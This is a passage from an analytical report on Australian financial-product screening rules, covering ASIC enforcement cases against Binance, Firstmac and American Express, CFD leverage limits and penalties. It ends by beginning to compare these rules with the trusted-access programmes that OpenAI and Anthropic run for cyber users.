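| Sophisticated investor (two clients) | Trading statements showing at least 60 large leveraged trades over four of the past eight quarters, or a certificate of relevant professional experience | Trading statements that did not span two years |
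| High-net-worth individual (three clients) | An accountant's certificate of A$2.5 million in net assets, or A$250,000 in income in each of the last two years | Certificates missing such details as the accountant's membership number, the firm's address or the date |
| Professional investor with large assets (two clients) | Proof of control over at least A$10 million | Financial statements with no clear connection to the client |
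| Professional investor as a public authority (one client) | Documents proving the status | A declaration in the name of a private individual |
| Professional investor as a licence holder (one client) | A financial services licence | The client's own signed claim, with no copy of the licence |
| Large business (one client) | A directors' statement of the number of employees | A statement for an individual's account |

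Several of these mistakes took no expertise to spot. A private individual is not a public authority, and ASIC keeps a public register of licence holders, which apparently nobody at Binance consulted. The accountants' certificates are harder to check. A careful reviewer would have sent them back as incomplete, but Cheung could not tell whether they were genuine even when preparing evidence for a court. A date and a membership number do not establish that the accountant wrote the certificate, so somebody has to contact the accountant to confirm it.

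Cheung could not determine from the files why reviewers had approved these clients, and he could not ask the two people who had led compliance because they had left the group. He thought the most likely causes were reviewers with too little knowledge and experience, and a failure to follow the firm's policy. Binance had a written policy that listed the documents for each category, and it had run a training session in June 2022. Two analysts from its global compliance team classified the applicants and reported indirectly to the compliance lead in Australia, but no senior staff monitored their reviews before or after a client was accepted.

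The affidavit is Binance's account of its own failure, based on ten files, and ASIC chose not to cross-examine Cheung. Justice Moshinsky accepted the affidavit but called it a "partial explanation", and took it to suggest that Binance's management had not taken its legal obligations seriously enough.

Binance found the problem in January 2023, while gathering information to answer statutory notices that ASIC had sent the month before. Its staff then reviewed every client, and by 25 February the firm had suspended all those affected. It could have done the same review at any time, since the evidence was already in its files.

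The misclassified clients lost about A$8.7 million on their trades and paid A$3.9 million in fees. Binance repaid them in full, with interest. It also agreed to a penalty of A$10 million for breaching its duties to make a TMD, give disclosure documents, train staff, handle complaints properly and provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". The penalty did not cover section 994E because there was no TMD for the sales to be consistent with.

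Of the 524 misclassified clients, Binance had admitted 59 as high-net-worth individuals or professional investors. These 59 clients made up 11 per cent of the group but accounted for 81 per cent of its trading losses. Binance had admitted them on the basis of documents, without the knowledge test, so human reviewers made the most expensive mistakes. The share of clients wrongly admitted is therefore a poor guide to the harm done.

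### How common the faults are

ASIC tends to sue where it expects to win, so court cases are not a representative sample. Its review of CFD issuers gives a broader picture. Between October 2024 and December 2025, ASIC met 52 issuers, close to the whole sector, and asked each to show how it was reaching its target market. It tested account opening at 48 of them, partly by having them demonstrate their questionnaires, and collected a year of client trading data from nearly all.

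Most of the questionnaires were flawed. Some omitted criteria in the firm's own TMD, such as vulnerability or trading experience, and others only had clients confirm that they were in the target market. Some firms combined two or three criteria in a single yes-or-no question. Others listed several investment objectives that suited CFD trading and one catch-all answer for everything else. Some firms also used prompts to tell applicants how to respond or encourage them to reconsider, and ASIC remarked that changing an answer doesn't change a client's circumstances.

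Many firms also had no "knock-out" questions, which end the application if the answer is disqualifying. They let through people who were plainly outside the target market and relied on staff to catch them later. Firms often failed to compare the TMD with data they already held on clients' income, savings and source of funds, which they had collected under anti-money-laundering rules. This comparison would have required no extra questions.

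ASIC describes these faults as common but does not give a figure for each. Besides the 39 firms that revised their target markets, 44 improved their questionnaires, 46 improved their websites and 42 improved how they monitored existing clients. Some firms made more than one of these changes. Many of the websites had overstated the benefits of CFDs or made it unclear that the firm sold CFDs and not actual shares. One firm amended almost 1,000 web pages. Three firms stopped taking on new clients because of deficiencies in their questionnaires, one of them within a week of ASIC's request.

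Direct attention from the regulator seems to have prompted these changes. ASIC had already published two reports on better and worse practice, based on reviews between 2022 and 2024, and it still found the same faults in questionnaires. Many firms had barely updated their TMDs since 2021, and a few updated them only in the days before their meeting with ASIC. The number of firms that revised their questionnaires is a measure of effort, and it doesn't show whether the new versions keep out more unsuitable people.

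ASIC later reported similar problems with other products. Its *MIU* (2026), the August issue of its newsletter for market firms, covered nine licensees that offered retail clients short-dated options, futures or fractional shares. For options and futures, ASIC found questionnaires that allowed repeated or unlimited attempts and were barely tailored to the trading strategies clients would use. It questioned whether such a process was testing understanding "or simply creating a pathway to trade". Five of the nine improved their compliance, two paused onboarding for certain products, and one left the Australian market. Because ASIC picked these nine firms for scrutiny, the findings don't show how common the fault is. The report came after ASIC had described the remedy in January and the Binance judgment, published in April, had criticised a test with unlimited attempts.

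### What a working check needs

Most of the failures in these cases involved people who answered truthfully or sent visibly inadequate documents. The firms needed to act on that information, and the most reliable way is to block the sale automatically after a disqualifying answer, so that the check doesn't depend on someone remembering to read the form. ASIC reports that many CFD issuers have added such knock-out answers, usually for the same client attributes they added to their TMDs.

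A knock-out also shows the applicant which answer to change, so some issuers now block rejected applicants permanently. Others impose a long wait and then check that the person's circumstances have changed. Quizzes need similar protection. The better ones draw harder questions from a larger pool, including some that ask the applicant to calculate a profit or the deposit a trade requires. These quizzes usually allow no more than two attempts, with a wait in between.

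Strict checks can also reject people who belong in the target market. Suppose a firm has nine knock-out questions, and each wrongly rejects 3 per cent of suitable applicants because they misread it or it is badly worded. If the errors are independent, the firm turns away 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24 per cent, of the people the product is for. Asking several questions about one criterion, as issuers often do for risk appetite, can reduce such errors. How many wrongful rejections a firm should tolerate depends on the harm from accepting unsuitable customers, which section 994E expressly requires firms to consider. For a leveraged product on which most clients lose money, wrongly rejecting someone usually does less harm than wrongly accepting them.

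None of this stops an applicant who lies consistently. To catch one, a firm has to check with an outside source, such as a public register or the accountant who supposedly signed the certificate. This is slower and costs more per person, so it is easier to justify when a firm admits few customers and each could do great damage, as with Binance's wealthiest clients.

Human reviewers need checking too, and a small sample of their work can reveal a problem. If one approval in ten is defective, a senior colleague who re-examines 30 randomly chosen approved files has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one bad one. At Binance, where 86 per cent of approvals were defective, three files would almost certainly have been enough, provided that the colleague knew what the law required. The sample has to come from the approvals, because studying Binance's 500 or so rejections would not have revealed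 that anything was wrong.

ASIC thinks a CFD issuer that relies only or mainly on a questionnaire, even a well-designed one, is unlikely to satisfy section 994E, because unsuitable sales are so likely and the harm so great. A questionnaire records what a client reports on one day, and someone who qualifies in January may have lost their job by June.

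## Distributors, monitoring and the duty to review

The DDO also require the issuer to keep checking after the sale whether its TMD is still appropriate. Distributors must report back to the issuer because they often deal with customers directly.

### What distributors must report

Under section 994F of the Corporations Act, a distributor must record how many complaints it receives about a product, what reasonable steps it took to sell the product consistently with the TMD, and any other information the TMD requires it to collect. The Act requires each report and response in the table below to be made as soon as practicable, and no later than 10 business days.

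| What happens | Who must act | What they must do | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reporting period for complaints ends | Distributor | Tell the issuer how many complaints it received | 994F(4) |
| A reporting period for other information ends | Distributor | Send the issuer what the TMD asks for | 994F(5) |
| The distributor becomes aware of a significant dealing that is inconsistent with the TMD | Distributor | Report it to the issuer | 994F(6) |
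| The issuer becomes aware of such a dealing | Issuer | Notify ASIC | 994G |
| The issuer learns of a review trigger or a similar warning sign | Issuer | Review the TMD or stop distribution, and tell distributors to do the same | 994C(3)–(5) |
| The distributor learns that the issuer has told distributors to stop | Distributor | Stop until the issuer has reviewed the TMD | 994C(6)–(7) |

The complaints report only has to include the number of complaints, so ten complaints about a slow website look the same as ten about lost savings. Parliament required a report even from distributors with no complaints, but ASIC (2024) changed the rule so that only distributors that received complaints have to report. This saves paperwork, but an issuer that receives no report can't tell whether there were no complaints or the distributor forgot to report them.

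An issuer that wants more information has to ask for it in the TMD. Financial planners recommend products from many issuers, and their professional association complained to ASIC that this rule gave issuers "open slather" to impose extra reporting on planners, product by product (FPA, 2021).

The Act doesn't define a "significant" dealing, so firms have to judge whether a few unsuitable sales amount to one. The duty to report also depends on the firm becoming aware of the problem, which may never happen if it leaves its customers' questionnaires unread, as Australian Unity did.

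### When an issuer must stop selling

An issuer can keep selling a product after a review trigger occurs if it reviews the TMD and, where the TMD is no longer appropriate, replaces it within 10 business days. That period starts when the issuer knows of the trigger, or ought to know. If the issuer misses the deadline, it must stop selling until it has finished. The same rules apply to any event or circumstance that would "reasonably suggest" the TMD is no longer appropriate, even if the issuer never listed it as a trigger.

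It is an offence to keep offering the product after missing a periodic review that the TMD requires. *Design and distributions obligations*, a commentary on ASIC's guide by the law firm Hall and Wilcox, says ASIC expects issuers with little experience of similar products to set shorter review intervals, and every TMD to name a significant dealing as a review trigger.

The time limits run one after another. A distributor that discovers a significant dealing outside the target market has 10 business days to tell the issuer. The issuer then has 10 business days to review the TMD or tell all its distributors to stop, and they have another 10 to do so. If everyone uses the full time, this takes six weeks. If the warning comes from complaint numbers that distributors report quarterly, the first deadline starts 13 weeks after a complaint made on the first day of the quarter. Sales could then lawfully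 continue for about 19 weeks after that complaint, although a firm that could practicably have acted sooner would be in breach.

### How Firstmac marketed a fund to its depositors

The first civil penalty case against a distributor under the DDO was against Firstmac, a large non-bank lender, according to ASIC's *Firstmac ordered to pay $8 million in penalties for failing to comply*. The facts here come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Firstmac Limited* (2024). Firstmac distributed a bank's term deposits. It also managed and promoted High Livez, an investment fund issued by a separate company, Perpetual. From about 2012, it marketed the fund to the deposit holders.

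The deposits normally lasted two years or less, and the Australian government guaranteed them up to A$250,000. High Livez had no guarantee, its price fluctuated, and the recommended investment period was three to five years. Perpetual's TMD excluded anyone who wanted guaranteed capital or might want their money back within two years.

Between October 2021 and September 2022, Firstmac sent the fund's product disclosure statement to 780 retail clients with term deposits. Some received it by email as their deposit neared maturity, with a form that offered High Livez as an option for their money. The customer relations manager sent the same email even to people who had told her they wanted a government guarantee or were not interested in the fund. She had never consulted the TMD in her work or been told to do so.

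Giving a retail client a disclosure statement counts as distribution, so Justice Downes held that a firm must take reasonable steps before sending the document. Risk warnings inside it do not qualify as reasonable steps, because the client reads them only after distribution.

Firstmac won some of the argument. Justice Downes accepted that reasonable steps need only create a real, rather than remote, chance that distribution will be consistent with the TMD. She also accepted that people who hold a guaranteed deposit don't necessarily want a guarantee for all their money. But some of them probably did. Firstmac's managers recognised this possibility and relied on the disclosure documents, the TMD on the website and the chance to speak to the customer relations manager. They had not trained her in the DDO and did not know what she was sending out. ASIC reported after the ruling that Justice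 Downes thought it "self-evident" that suitable ways to reduce the risk were available. An obvious first step would have been to ask depositors about the two excluded objectives before writing to them.

The Federal Court of Australia set the penalty in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Firstmac Limited (Penalty Hearing)* (2025). ASIC asked for A$25 million and Firstmac suggested A$4 million to A$4.5 million. Justice Downes imposed A$8 million for 831 contraventions, made up of 115 emails and 716 letters. Only one recipient had invested in the fund. That person lost about A$184.71 on A$50,000, and there was no evidence that the mailing had prompted the investment. Firstmac earned A$150 in fees from the investment.

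The size of the penalty reflected the risk to customers and the need to deter other firms. Justice Downes called Firstmac's conduct "objectively reckless", meaning that it had failed to appreciate an obvious risk. Firstmac sent all 716 letters in August 2022, five months after ASIC had asked how it marketed the fund to depositors. Four weeks before the letters went out, an in-house lawyer had warned that sending them carried some risk while ASIC was investigating. Even so, The Adviser reported that the judge considered ASIC's figure "excessive", partly because the law was untested.

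Routine reports to Perpetual would probably not have exposed the campaign. There had been only one sale, so there were few customers to complain and no obvious significant dealing. The most useful evidence was depositors' remarks to the customer relations manager, and a distributor has to pass on such remarks only if the TMD requires it.

### American Express and the cancelled applications

In the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v American Express Australia Limited* (2024), American Express had plenty of relevant figures but no agreed way of acting on them. The case concerned two credit cards that the company issued jointly with the department store David Jones. Customers made 80 to 90 per cent of successful applications in the store, where they could get 10 to 30 per cent off their purchases if American Express approved them on the spot.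 If approval was conditional on further documents, the customer still got the discount and some credit to spend that day, but the application lapsed if the documents didn't arrive within 45 days.

Many people never completed their application. Staff training material from October 2021 suggested some only wanted the discount and others had not understood they were applying for a credit card with an annual fee. American Express called these lapsed or withdrawn applications "cancellations" and counted them separately from rejected applications.

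The cancellation rate averaged 52 per cent in 2020. The company aimed for 45 per cent in 2021 and later lowered the target to 35. In monthly reports between January and May 2022, the rate ranged from 42 to 60 per cent, and it was 60 per cent by 11 May despite repeated efforts to reduce it. If most applicants were abandoning the card, it was no longer reasonable to conclude that people who got it in the store were likely to be in its target market, or that it was likely to suit them.

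The TMD for the cheaper card listed "abnormal cancellation rates" as a review trigger, but nobody had defined "abnormal". The cancellation rate had averaged 52 per cent even before the DDO began, so staff could easily have regarded 60 per cent as just a bad month. Past rates are a poor benchmark when they were already too high. If American Express had used its own 35 per cent target as the trigger, every one of those monthly reports in 2022 would have led to a review.

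Responsibility was just as unclear. An internal guide made product managers responsible for deciding whether a review trigger had occurred, but they did not know this and did not attend the monthly meetings about cancellations. The director who ran the partnership with David Jones attended the meetings and knew about the triggers, but never considered whether the figures might be one.

In court, ASIC relied on the broader rule about circumstances that suggest a TMD is no longer appropriate, not on the vague trigger. American Express ought to have recognised such a circumstance by 11 May, so its 10 business days ran out on 24 May. It carried on for a further 41 days, until 5 July. In that time it received 4,146 in-store applications and issued 830 cards to in-store applicants. There was no evidence of quantifiable loss to customers, and the company made no significant profit from the breach.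 The agreed penalty was A$8 million.

American Express's penalty would have been A$10.8 million if the Federal Court of Australia had found that it also broke its duty to tell David Jones to stop selling. Both sides said it had, but Justice Jackman disagreed. An issuer must stop selling a product if it ought to know that the product's target market determination (TMD) is in doubt. It must warn distributors only if it actually knows this, and failing to do so is a criminal offence. An issuer that doesn't know because it failed to understand its own figures therefore has no duty to warn distributors.

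American Express has since written a policy on review triggers that specifies who makes the decision. Product managers now present their figures at a monthly meeting, where attendees consider whether any figure amounts to a trigger.

### What CFD issuers were watching

ASIC's 2024–25 review of CFD issuers found that most had relied on their account-opening checks and done little or no monitoring of how clients fared afterwards. Those that did monitor accounts were mainly looking for signs of money laundering, such as unusually large deposits. ASIC had raised similar concerns before. The law firm CBP (2023) reported that an earlier ASIC review of investment products had found room for improvement in how issuers used review triggers, and in September 2024 ASIC again noted limited monitoring of consumer outcomes.

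CFD issuers already had data that could have alerted them to problems with CFDs on options. In the year to June 2024, 85 per cent of retail clients who traded these products lost money, compared with 68 per cent of all retail CFD clients. CFDs on options are in effect leveraged twice, because an option already magnifies price movements. ASIC thought issuers who had monitored results might have realised that they had defined the target market badly or that the product was unsuitable.

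Results also differed by sales channel. Among new retail clients, 74 per cent of those who came through paid online advertising lost money, compared with 65 per cent of those who came through referrals. The difference is a good reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove that advertising attracts unsuitable people, since the groups may differ in other ways. Some issuers could not have made the comparison because they didn't know where their clients had come from.

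During the review, 42 issuers made improvements, including alerts that compare a client's losses or deposits with the income and savings the client declared when opening the account. Other alerts respond to repeated losing positions, or to the forced closure of trades when a client's deposit runs low. Some firms search client messages for words that suggest distress. One of the few issuers with good practices had a "vulnerable client dashboard", updated every two hours, which showed losses as a share of each client's declared wealth. The better procedures also state who reviews an alert and what happens next, which American Express had failed to decide. ASIC did not report whether the changes had reduced losses.

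### Early and late warnings

Lagging triggers respond to harm that has already happened, while leading triggers respond to conditions that tend to come before it. American Express's TMDs contained both types, and the CFD review suggests several more.

| Possible trigger | Type | What has happened by the time it fires |
|---|---|---|
| High rates of default or hardship | Lagging | Borrowers cannot repay |
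| An unexpectedly high number of complaints | Lagging | Customers have suffered a problem, noticed it and complained |
| Most clients losing money over a year | Lagging | The money has gone |
| Many cancelled applications | Leading | People have misunderstood the product, but most of those who cancelled never got a permanent card |
| Deposits that are large for the client's declared income | Leading | The client has paid in the money but may not have lost it yet |
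| A rise in fees or interest rates | Leading | The terms have changed, but customers have not yet paid much more |

Complaints are a particularly slow signal. If one in 20 harmed clients complains and the TMD requires a review after 20 complaints, about 400 clients will have been harmed before a review is required. In the year to June 2024, the 133,674 retail clients who lost money on CFDs lost A$458 million, or about A$3,400 each. At that average, 400 clients would have lost a total of nearly A$1.4 million.

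Annual reviews also come late for a product that people soon abandon. Of the retail clients who placed their first CFD trade between July and September 2023, 67 per cent had stopped trading by the following June. A review at the end of that year could improve the product for later clients, but most of this group would already have left.

Some of this delay is tolerable in financial regulation because most individual losses are modest and the firm knows whom to repay. Clients have six years to sue for losses caused by a breach of the main duties, and ASIC can ask a court to order refunds for people who have not sued. ASIC obtained more than A$39 million for retail CFD clients in about a year, although most of it was for breaches of its trading restrictions rather than unsuitable sales. But refunds can be slow. The exotic CFD that ASIC questioned went on sale in November 2020, and its clients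 waited until the review to get their money back. A few people also lose far more than they can afford, and a refund years later does not undo harm such as having had to sell a house.

A review triggered only by accumulated harm is of little use when a single customer can do irreversible damage to strangers, as one could with an AI model capable of hacking.

Leading triggers reduce the delay but cause more false alarms, especially for products with few customers. Suppose a sound credit card has a cancellation rate of 35 per cent, and its TMD requires a review in any month when the rate exceeds 45 per cent. American Express was receiving about 3,000 in-store applications a month, and at that volume chance alone would almost never push the rate that high. With only 30 applications a month, chance would do so about one month in eight. The issuer of the smaller card would do better to combine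 several months' figures, or to phone the dozen or so people who cancelled and ask them why.

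## Stop orders, product restrictions and penalties

When a firm doesn't fix or withdraw an unsuitable product, ASIC has three main tools. A stop order halts sales immediately. A product intervention order changes or bans a type of product for all retail clients, but making one can take more than a year. ASIC can also ask a court to impose a civil penalty, which usually comes years after the first breach.

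### Stop orders

An interim stop order bars a firm from dealing in a product with retail clients, giving them the product's disclosure statement or recommending it in general advice. ASIC can issue the order without going to court, and it lasts 21 days unless ASIC revokes it earlier. ASIC can also prolong the ban. InvestorDaily's *ASIC issues first DDO stop orders* reported that UGC, one of the first firms affected, received further orders with no end date to give it more time to respond.

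ASIC made its first interim stop orders in June 2022, eight months after the DDO began, according to Mondaq's *ASIC's enforcement priorities in design and distribution*. Mallesons' *Enforcement action ahead* counted 88 by about October 2024. By mid-2026 the total was 97, along with two final orders (ASIC 2026). The pace therefore fell from about three a month to fewer than one every two months.

The slowdown does not mean firms had stopped making mistakes. ASIC's review of CFD issuers found faults across the sector but led to only one stop order, against FXCM, while 39 firms changed their target markets. Because ASIC can halt sales, firms have good reason to cooperate before it does.

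The two most recent orders in ASIC's count concerned two products in a fund run by Stratfund. One product lent money to property developers, and its TMD included people who wanted to preserve their capital, might invest up to 75 per cent of their investable assets and needed to withdraw money every year. But the product was not designed to preserve capital, and investors had to stay in for at least four years. In response to the orders, Stratfund amended both TMDs, lowering the share of assets to 25 per cent, and ASIC revoked the orders on 20 July 2026.

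ASIC left existing investors to review whether the products still suited them. A stop order prevents further sales under a faulty TMD but does not undo earlier ones. ASIC issued its order against FXCM, for example, seven weeks after the date of the TMD it objected to.

### Product intervention orders

Rewriting the TMD achieves little if the product itself is the problem. In that case, ASIC can use a product intervention order to restrict or ban the product. For example, ASIC banned the sale of binary options to retail clients from 3 May 2021 (ASIC, 2022) and later extended the ban until 2031. Binary options are bets that pay a fixed sum if a price meets some condition and nothing if it doesn't.

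ASIC restricted CFDs through an order that took effect on 29 March 2021. Its main condition is a leverage limit, which ASIC's *Extension of the CFD product intervention order* (2021) sets out by type of underlying asset. The last column applies the earlier 1/L rule.

| Underlying asset | Maximum leverage | Adverse price move that wipes out the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Major currency pair | 30 to 1 | 3.3 per cent |
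| Minor currency pair, gold or major share index | 20 to 1 | 5 per cent |
| Other commodity or minor share index | 10 to 1 | 10 per cent |
| Share or other asset | 5 to 1 | 20 per cent |
| Crypto-asset | 2 to 1 | 50 per cent |

Before the order, issuers typically offered leverage of 500 to 1 on major currencies, so a move of 0.2 per cent against the client was enough to wipe out the deposit.

The order also requires issuers to start closing a client's positions when the account falls below half the required margin. If a client deposits A$1,000 and uses all of it as margin for an A$20,000 position, the issuer must start closing the position once the account drops below A$500, which happens if the price falls by just over 2.5 per cent. Clients cannot lose more than the money in their account, and issuers may not offer gifts or trading credit to attract them. None of these protections applies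 to wholesale clients.

ASIC took 19 months to put these limits in place. It began consulting on 22 August 2019, made the order on 22 October 2020 and gave firms another five months to prepare. During five volatile weeks in March and April 2020, while firms could still offer the old leverage, retail clients of 13 issuers made a net loss of more than A$774 million. Earlier limits would probably have prevented some of that loss.

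The order also expires on 23 May 2027 unless ASIC extends it with the government minister's approval. ASIC sought views until 9 November 2026 on keeping it for another ten years (Hobart, 2026, *ASIC Proposes 10-Year CFD Order Extension to 2037*). Many firms and traders may object, since ifa's *CFD product intervention order extended by ASIC* reported that responses to the previous extension were largely unsupportive of the leverage limits.

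ASIC also wants the order to cover CFDs settled in digital assets, which may currently fall outside it. This resembles the gap in the Bit Trade case, where margin lending purely in cryptocurrency appeared to fall outside the DDO because of its legal form. Hobart adds that ASIC has asked whether retail clients should have any access to CFDs on options where losses can exceed the option's price.

#### Breaches and refunds

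Regulators need to supervise even a numerical limit. In 2024 ASIC found some issuers giving "margin discounts" to clients who held opposite positions in the same asset. At 20 to 1 leverage, a client with a A$10,000 bet on an index rising and another on it falling should deposit A$500 for each. An issuer that calculated margin on the difference would require no deposit. The client cannot profit from the pair because the two positions cancel out, but still pays costs on both, and closing one brings a sudden demand for more margin. ASIC found that more than half the sector had broken the order in this way.

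After ASIC intervened, 28 issuers refunded more than A$36 million to affected clients. These refunds make up most of the roughly A$39 million that ASIC secured for over 38,000 CFD investors, or about A$1,000 each. The margin refunds covered fees and other costs, with interest. Clients who lost money on ordinary CFD trades generally received no refund.

### How courts set penalties

For each contravention by a company, the maximum civil penalty is the greatest of:

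- 50,000 penalty units (a penalty unit is a sum of money set by law);
- three times the benefit the company gained and the detriment it avoided, if the court can determine this;
- 10 per cent of the company's annual turnover, up to a ceiling of 2.5 million penalty units.

The maximum penalty per contravention in the Binance case depended on the value of a penalty unit. It was A$11.1 million until the end of 2022, when a unit was worth A$222, and A$13.75 million for the next six months, when a unit was worth A$275. The parties counted at least 1,401 contraventions, which would give a theoretical maximum of more than A$15 billion. Justice Moshinsky considered it unhelpful to calculate such a total and instead accepted that the contraventions formed four courses of conduct.

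The court's aim is to deter the same firm from doing it again (specific deterrence) and to deter others (general deterrence). Binance's Australian derivatives business had closed, so general deterrence mattered more. Justice Moshinsky also considered the harm, the full refunds, the firm's cooperation and the lack of any suggestion that it had acted deliberately. The wider group's resources were also relevant. The Australian derivatives company had net assets of about A$0.7 million in 2024, while a sister company in Australia had about A$200 million.

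ASIC and the firm had agreed on a penalty of A$10 million and asked the court to approve it. Such agreements avoid a contested trial, but the judge then hears from two parties who want the same result and have written the facts together. At the hearing on 23 December 2025, Justice Moshinsky told them that their agreed facts did not explain in enough detail how the contraventions had happened. Without that detail, the judge could not decide whether A$10 million was enough to deter, because a decision to save money on compliance calls for more deterrence than a clerical slip.

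Binance blamed inexperienced reviewers in its affidavit of 20 March 2026, and the court ordered the agreed penalty a week later. The judge's request delayed the case by three months and left the amount unchanged, but it put on record how the vetting had failed, which other firms can learn from.

Whether a penalty of A$10 million deters a firm depends on how likely it is to be caught. Binance collected A$3.9 million in fees from the misclassified clients and paid A$23.1 million in penalty and compensation. Leaving aside legal costs and any loss of its licence, a firm that did the same deliberately would still profit on average if ASIC had less than about a 17 per cent chance of catching it (3.9 ÷ 23.1).

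### Penalties and delays under the DDO

The table covers the five DDO penalty cases from earlier sections. Delays are in calendar months, and the ranges for Australian Unity cover all of 2025.

| Firm | Conduct | Penalty ordered | Amount | Customers affected | From first breach | From last breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | May to July 2022 | July 2024 | A$8 million | 830 in-store applicants who received cards | 26 months | 24 months |
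| Bit Trade | October 2021 to about September 2024 | December 2024 | A$8 million | 1,163 by August 2023 | 38 months | About 3 months |
| Firstmac | October 2021 to September 2022 | January 2025 | A$8 million | 780 | 39 months | 28 months |
| Australian Unity | October 2021 to August 2023 | 2025 | A$7.125 million | Investors in 328 sales | 39 to 50 months | 17 to 28 months |
| Binance | July 2022 to April 2023 | March 2026 | A$10 million | 524 | 44 months | 35 months |

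Every penalty came more than two years after the first breach, and most came more than three years after it. The short gap between Bit Trade's last breach and its penalty is misleading, because the firm kept offering the product for about a year after ASIC sued.

The penalties are close together, although known customer losses ranged from about A$185 at Firstmac to A$8.7 million at Binance. American Express, Australian Unity and Binance agreed their penalties with ASIC. In the two cases where the parties disagreed, the court imposed 40 per cent of the amount ASIC sought from Bit Trade and 32 per cent of the amount it sought from Firstmac.

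### Union Standard

In June 2026 the Federal Court ordered penalties of A$300.2 million against the CFD issuer Union Standard and two firms that had operated under its licence, EuropeFX and TradeFred. The total was 30 times the largest DDO penalty, but the conduct took place between 2018 and 2020, before the DDO rules applied. The main breach was systematic unconscionable conduct.

ASIC (2026) describes how account managers at EuropeFX and TradeFred pressed inexperienced people to deposit more and more money, including from retirement savings and credit cards. The two firms earned most of their revenue from customers' losses, which exceeded A$83 million. Justice Wigney called EuropeFX's contraventions "egregious, deliberate and flagrant", whereas the DDO cases mostly concerned careless systems.

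| Firm | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Union Standard | A$156.7 million |
| EuropeFX | A$114.1 million |
| TradeFred | A$29.4 million |

ASIC obtained court orders restraining EuropeFX's and TradeFred's assets in 2019. It sued in December 2020 and won on liability four years later, but the penalties took another 18 months. By then Union Standard and TradeFred had long been insolvent, and customers were still trying to recover their money. Much of the A$300.2 million in penalties may never be paid, although the amount could still deter other firms.

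The case also distorts ASIC's overall record. Shome (2026) calculated in *Contracts for a Third of the Bill* that the case made up about 36 per cent of the A$830 million in civil penalties that ASIC secured in 2025–26, its highest annual total. Binance's penalty was about 1 per cent of that total.

### Did the CFD limits reduce losses?

Of these measures, the leverage limits have the best evidence. ASIC collected data from 59 issuers for the year before the CFD order and the first three months under it. Retail clients' net losses fell from an average of A$372 million a quarter to A$22 million. The share of retail accounts that lost money in a quarter fell from 64 per cent to 50 per cent.

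Lower leverage makes each bet smaller, which should reduce both winnings and losses. Between the quarter before the order and the quarter after, the average loss on a losing account fell by 50 per cent, and the average profit on a winning account fell by 62 per cent. Clients as a group lose money on CFDs, so smaller bets reduce their total losses.

ASIC checked in two ways whether the order was the cause. A regression that controlled for market volatility still linked the order to fewer losing accounts and fewer forced closures. ASIC also used wholesale clients, whom the order did not cover, as a comparison group, and the share of their accounts losing money stayed at about 63 per cent. But the makeup of this group had changed. The number of active wholesale accounts had risen ninefold in a year, mostly because issuers had reclassified retail clients, who lost their protection as a result.

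Some of the reduction also came from issuers moving clients offshore. Six of the ten issuers ASIC surveyed had together moved about 50,000 foreign clients to offshore subsidiaries, typically in countries without similar limits. Any losses those clients made there no longer appeared in the Australian figures.

The improvement lasted at least six months. Hobart reports average net losses of A$33 million a quarter over that period, 91 per cent below the earlier level. The six months ended just before the DDO began on 5 October 2021, so screening under those rules cannot have caused this early fall.

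Later figures are less encouraging. In 2023–24, retail clients who lost money lost a total of A$458 million, while 57,183 others made A$172 million. Retail clients' net loss was therefore A$286 million, or about A$71 million a quarter. Dividing net losses by the number of active clients gives a rough comparison.

| Quarterly figures for retail clients | Year before the order | First quarter under it | 2023–24 average |
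|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss | A$372 million | A$22 million | A$71 million |
| Active clients or accounts | 512,000 | 358,000 | 110,000 |
| Net loss per active client or account | About A$730 | About A$60 | About A$650 |

Total losses in 2023–24 were still 81 per cent lower than before the order, but there were 79 per cent fewer clients, so the loss per client had almost returned to its old level. That loss per client includes trading fees. Without them it would be about A$420, which puts the fall since before the order somewhere between a tenth and two-fifths.

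Most of the lasting reduction came from having fewer clients. ASIC suggests that the order itself, the departure of foreign clients and high client turnover may all have contributed to the decline in clients. The leverage limits may still be working, because the remaining clients may trade more or have more money, and markets in 2023–24 were different from those in the pandemic.

A client's chance of losing money seems to have changed little. In 2017, 63 per cent of clients trading currency CFDs and 72 per cent of those trading other CFDs lost money over 12 months. In 2023–24, 68 per cent of all retail CFD clients lost money. The consumer group CHOICE supported keeping the order but said in its submission on the first extension that the order had "reduced - but not removed" the harm.

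Wholesale clients, who have neither leverage limits nor TMDs to protect them, fared worse. They made up 6 per cent of CFD clients in 2023–24, yet the 8,402 who lost money lost A$738 million, or about A$88,000 each. Many may have been rich speculators who could afford the losses. ASIC has begun to review how issuers classify clients, because some of these clients may belong under retail protection.

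### Did screening help?

There appears to be no comparable before-and-after study of the DDO. The 2023–24 figures date from when the rules were in force, but ASIC later found that most issuers' questionnaires were flawed, so the figures provide little evidence of what good screening could achieve.

A test that rejects few people cannot prevent much harm. ASIC alleged that eToro's first screening test excluded 8 per cent of retail applicants. If those people would otherwise have lost as much as everyone else, rejecting them would reduce total losses by only 8 per cent. A leverage limit applies to every retail client, including those who answer the questionnaire dishonestly. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a safeguard that applies to every ordinary user, whatever they say about themselves, but it also restricts people who could have used the full product without trouble.

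Total losses are a poor measure of screening, which is meant to direct a risky product to people who can afford to lose money. Screening could work well even if 68 per cent of clients lost money. A better measure would be the share of clients who lose more than, say, a tenth of their savings, which issuers could estimate from what clients declare when they open an account.

ASIC could soon make a better comparison, between the share of savings lost by clients in 2023–24 and by later clients. During its review, which ended in December 2025, 44 issuers improved their questionnaires while the leverage limits stayed the same, so better screening would be a plausible reason for any fall in that share. But 42 issuers also improved their monitoring, which could explain a fall too.

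## How OpenAI and Anthropic sort their users

Through trusted access programmes, OpenAI and Anthropic vet users who want fewer restrictions and relax some safeguards for those they approve. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). Both started in 2026, and the companies have already rewritten the rules several times.

### From a pilot to Daybreak

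OpenAI began with a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work alone for hours or even days. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions that treated defenders and attackers alike had hindered honest work, so the pilot considered who users were as well as what they asked. Security teams that needed even more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only scheme. Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies and were not allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization.

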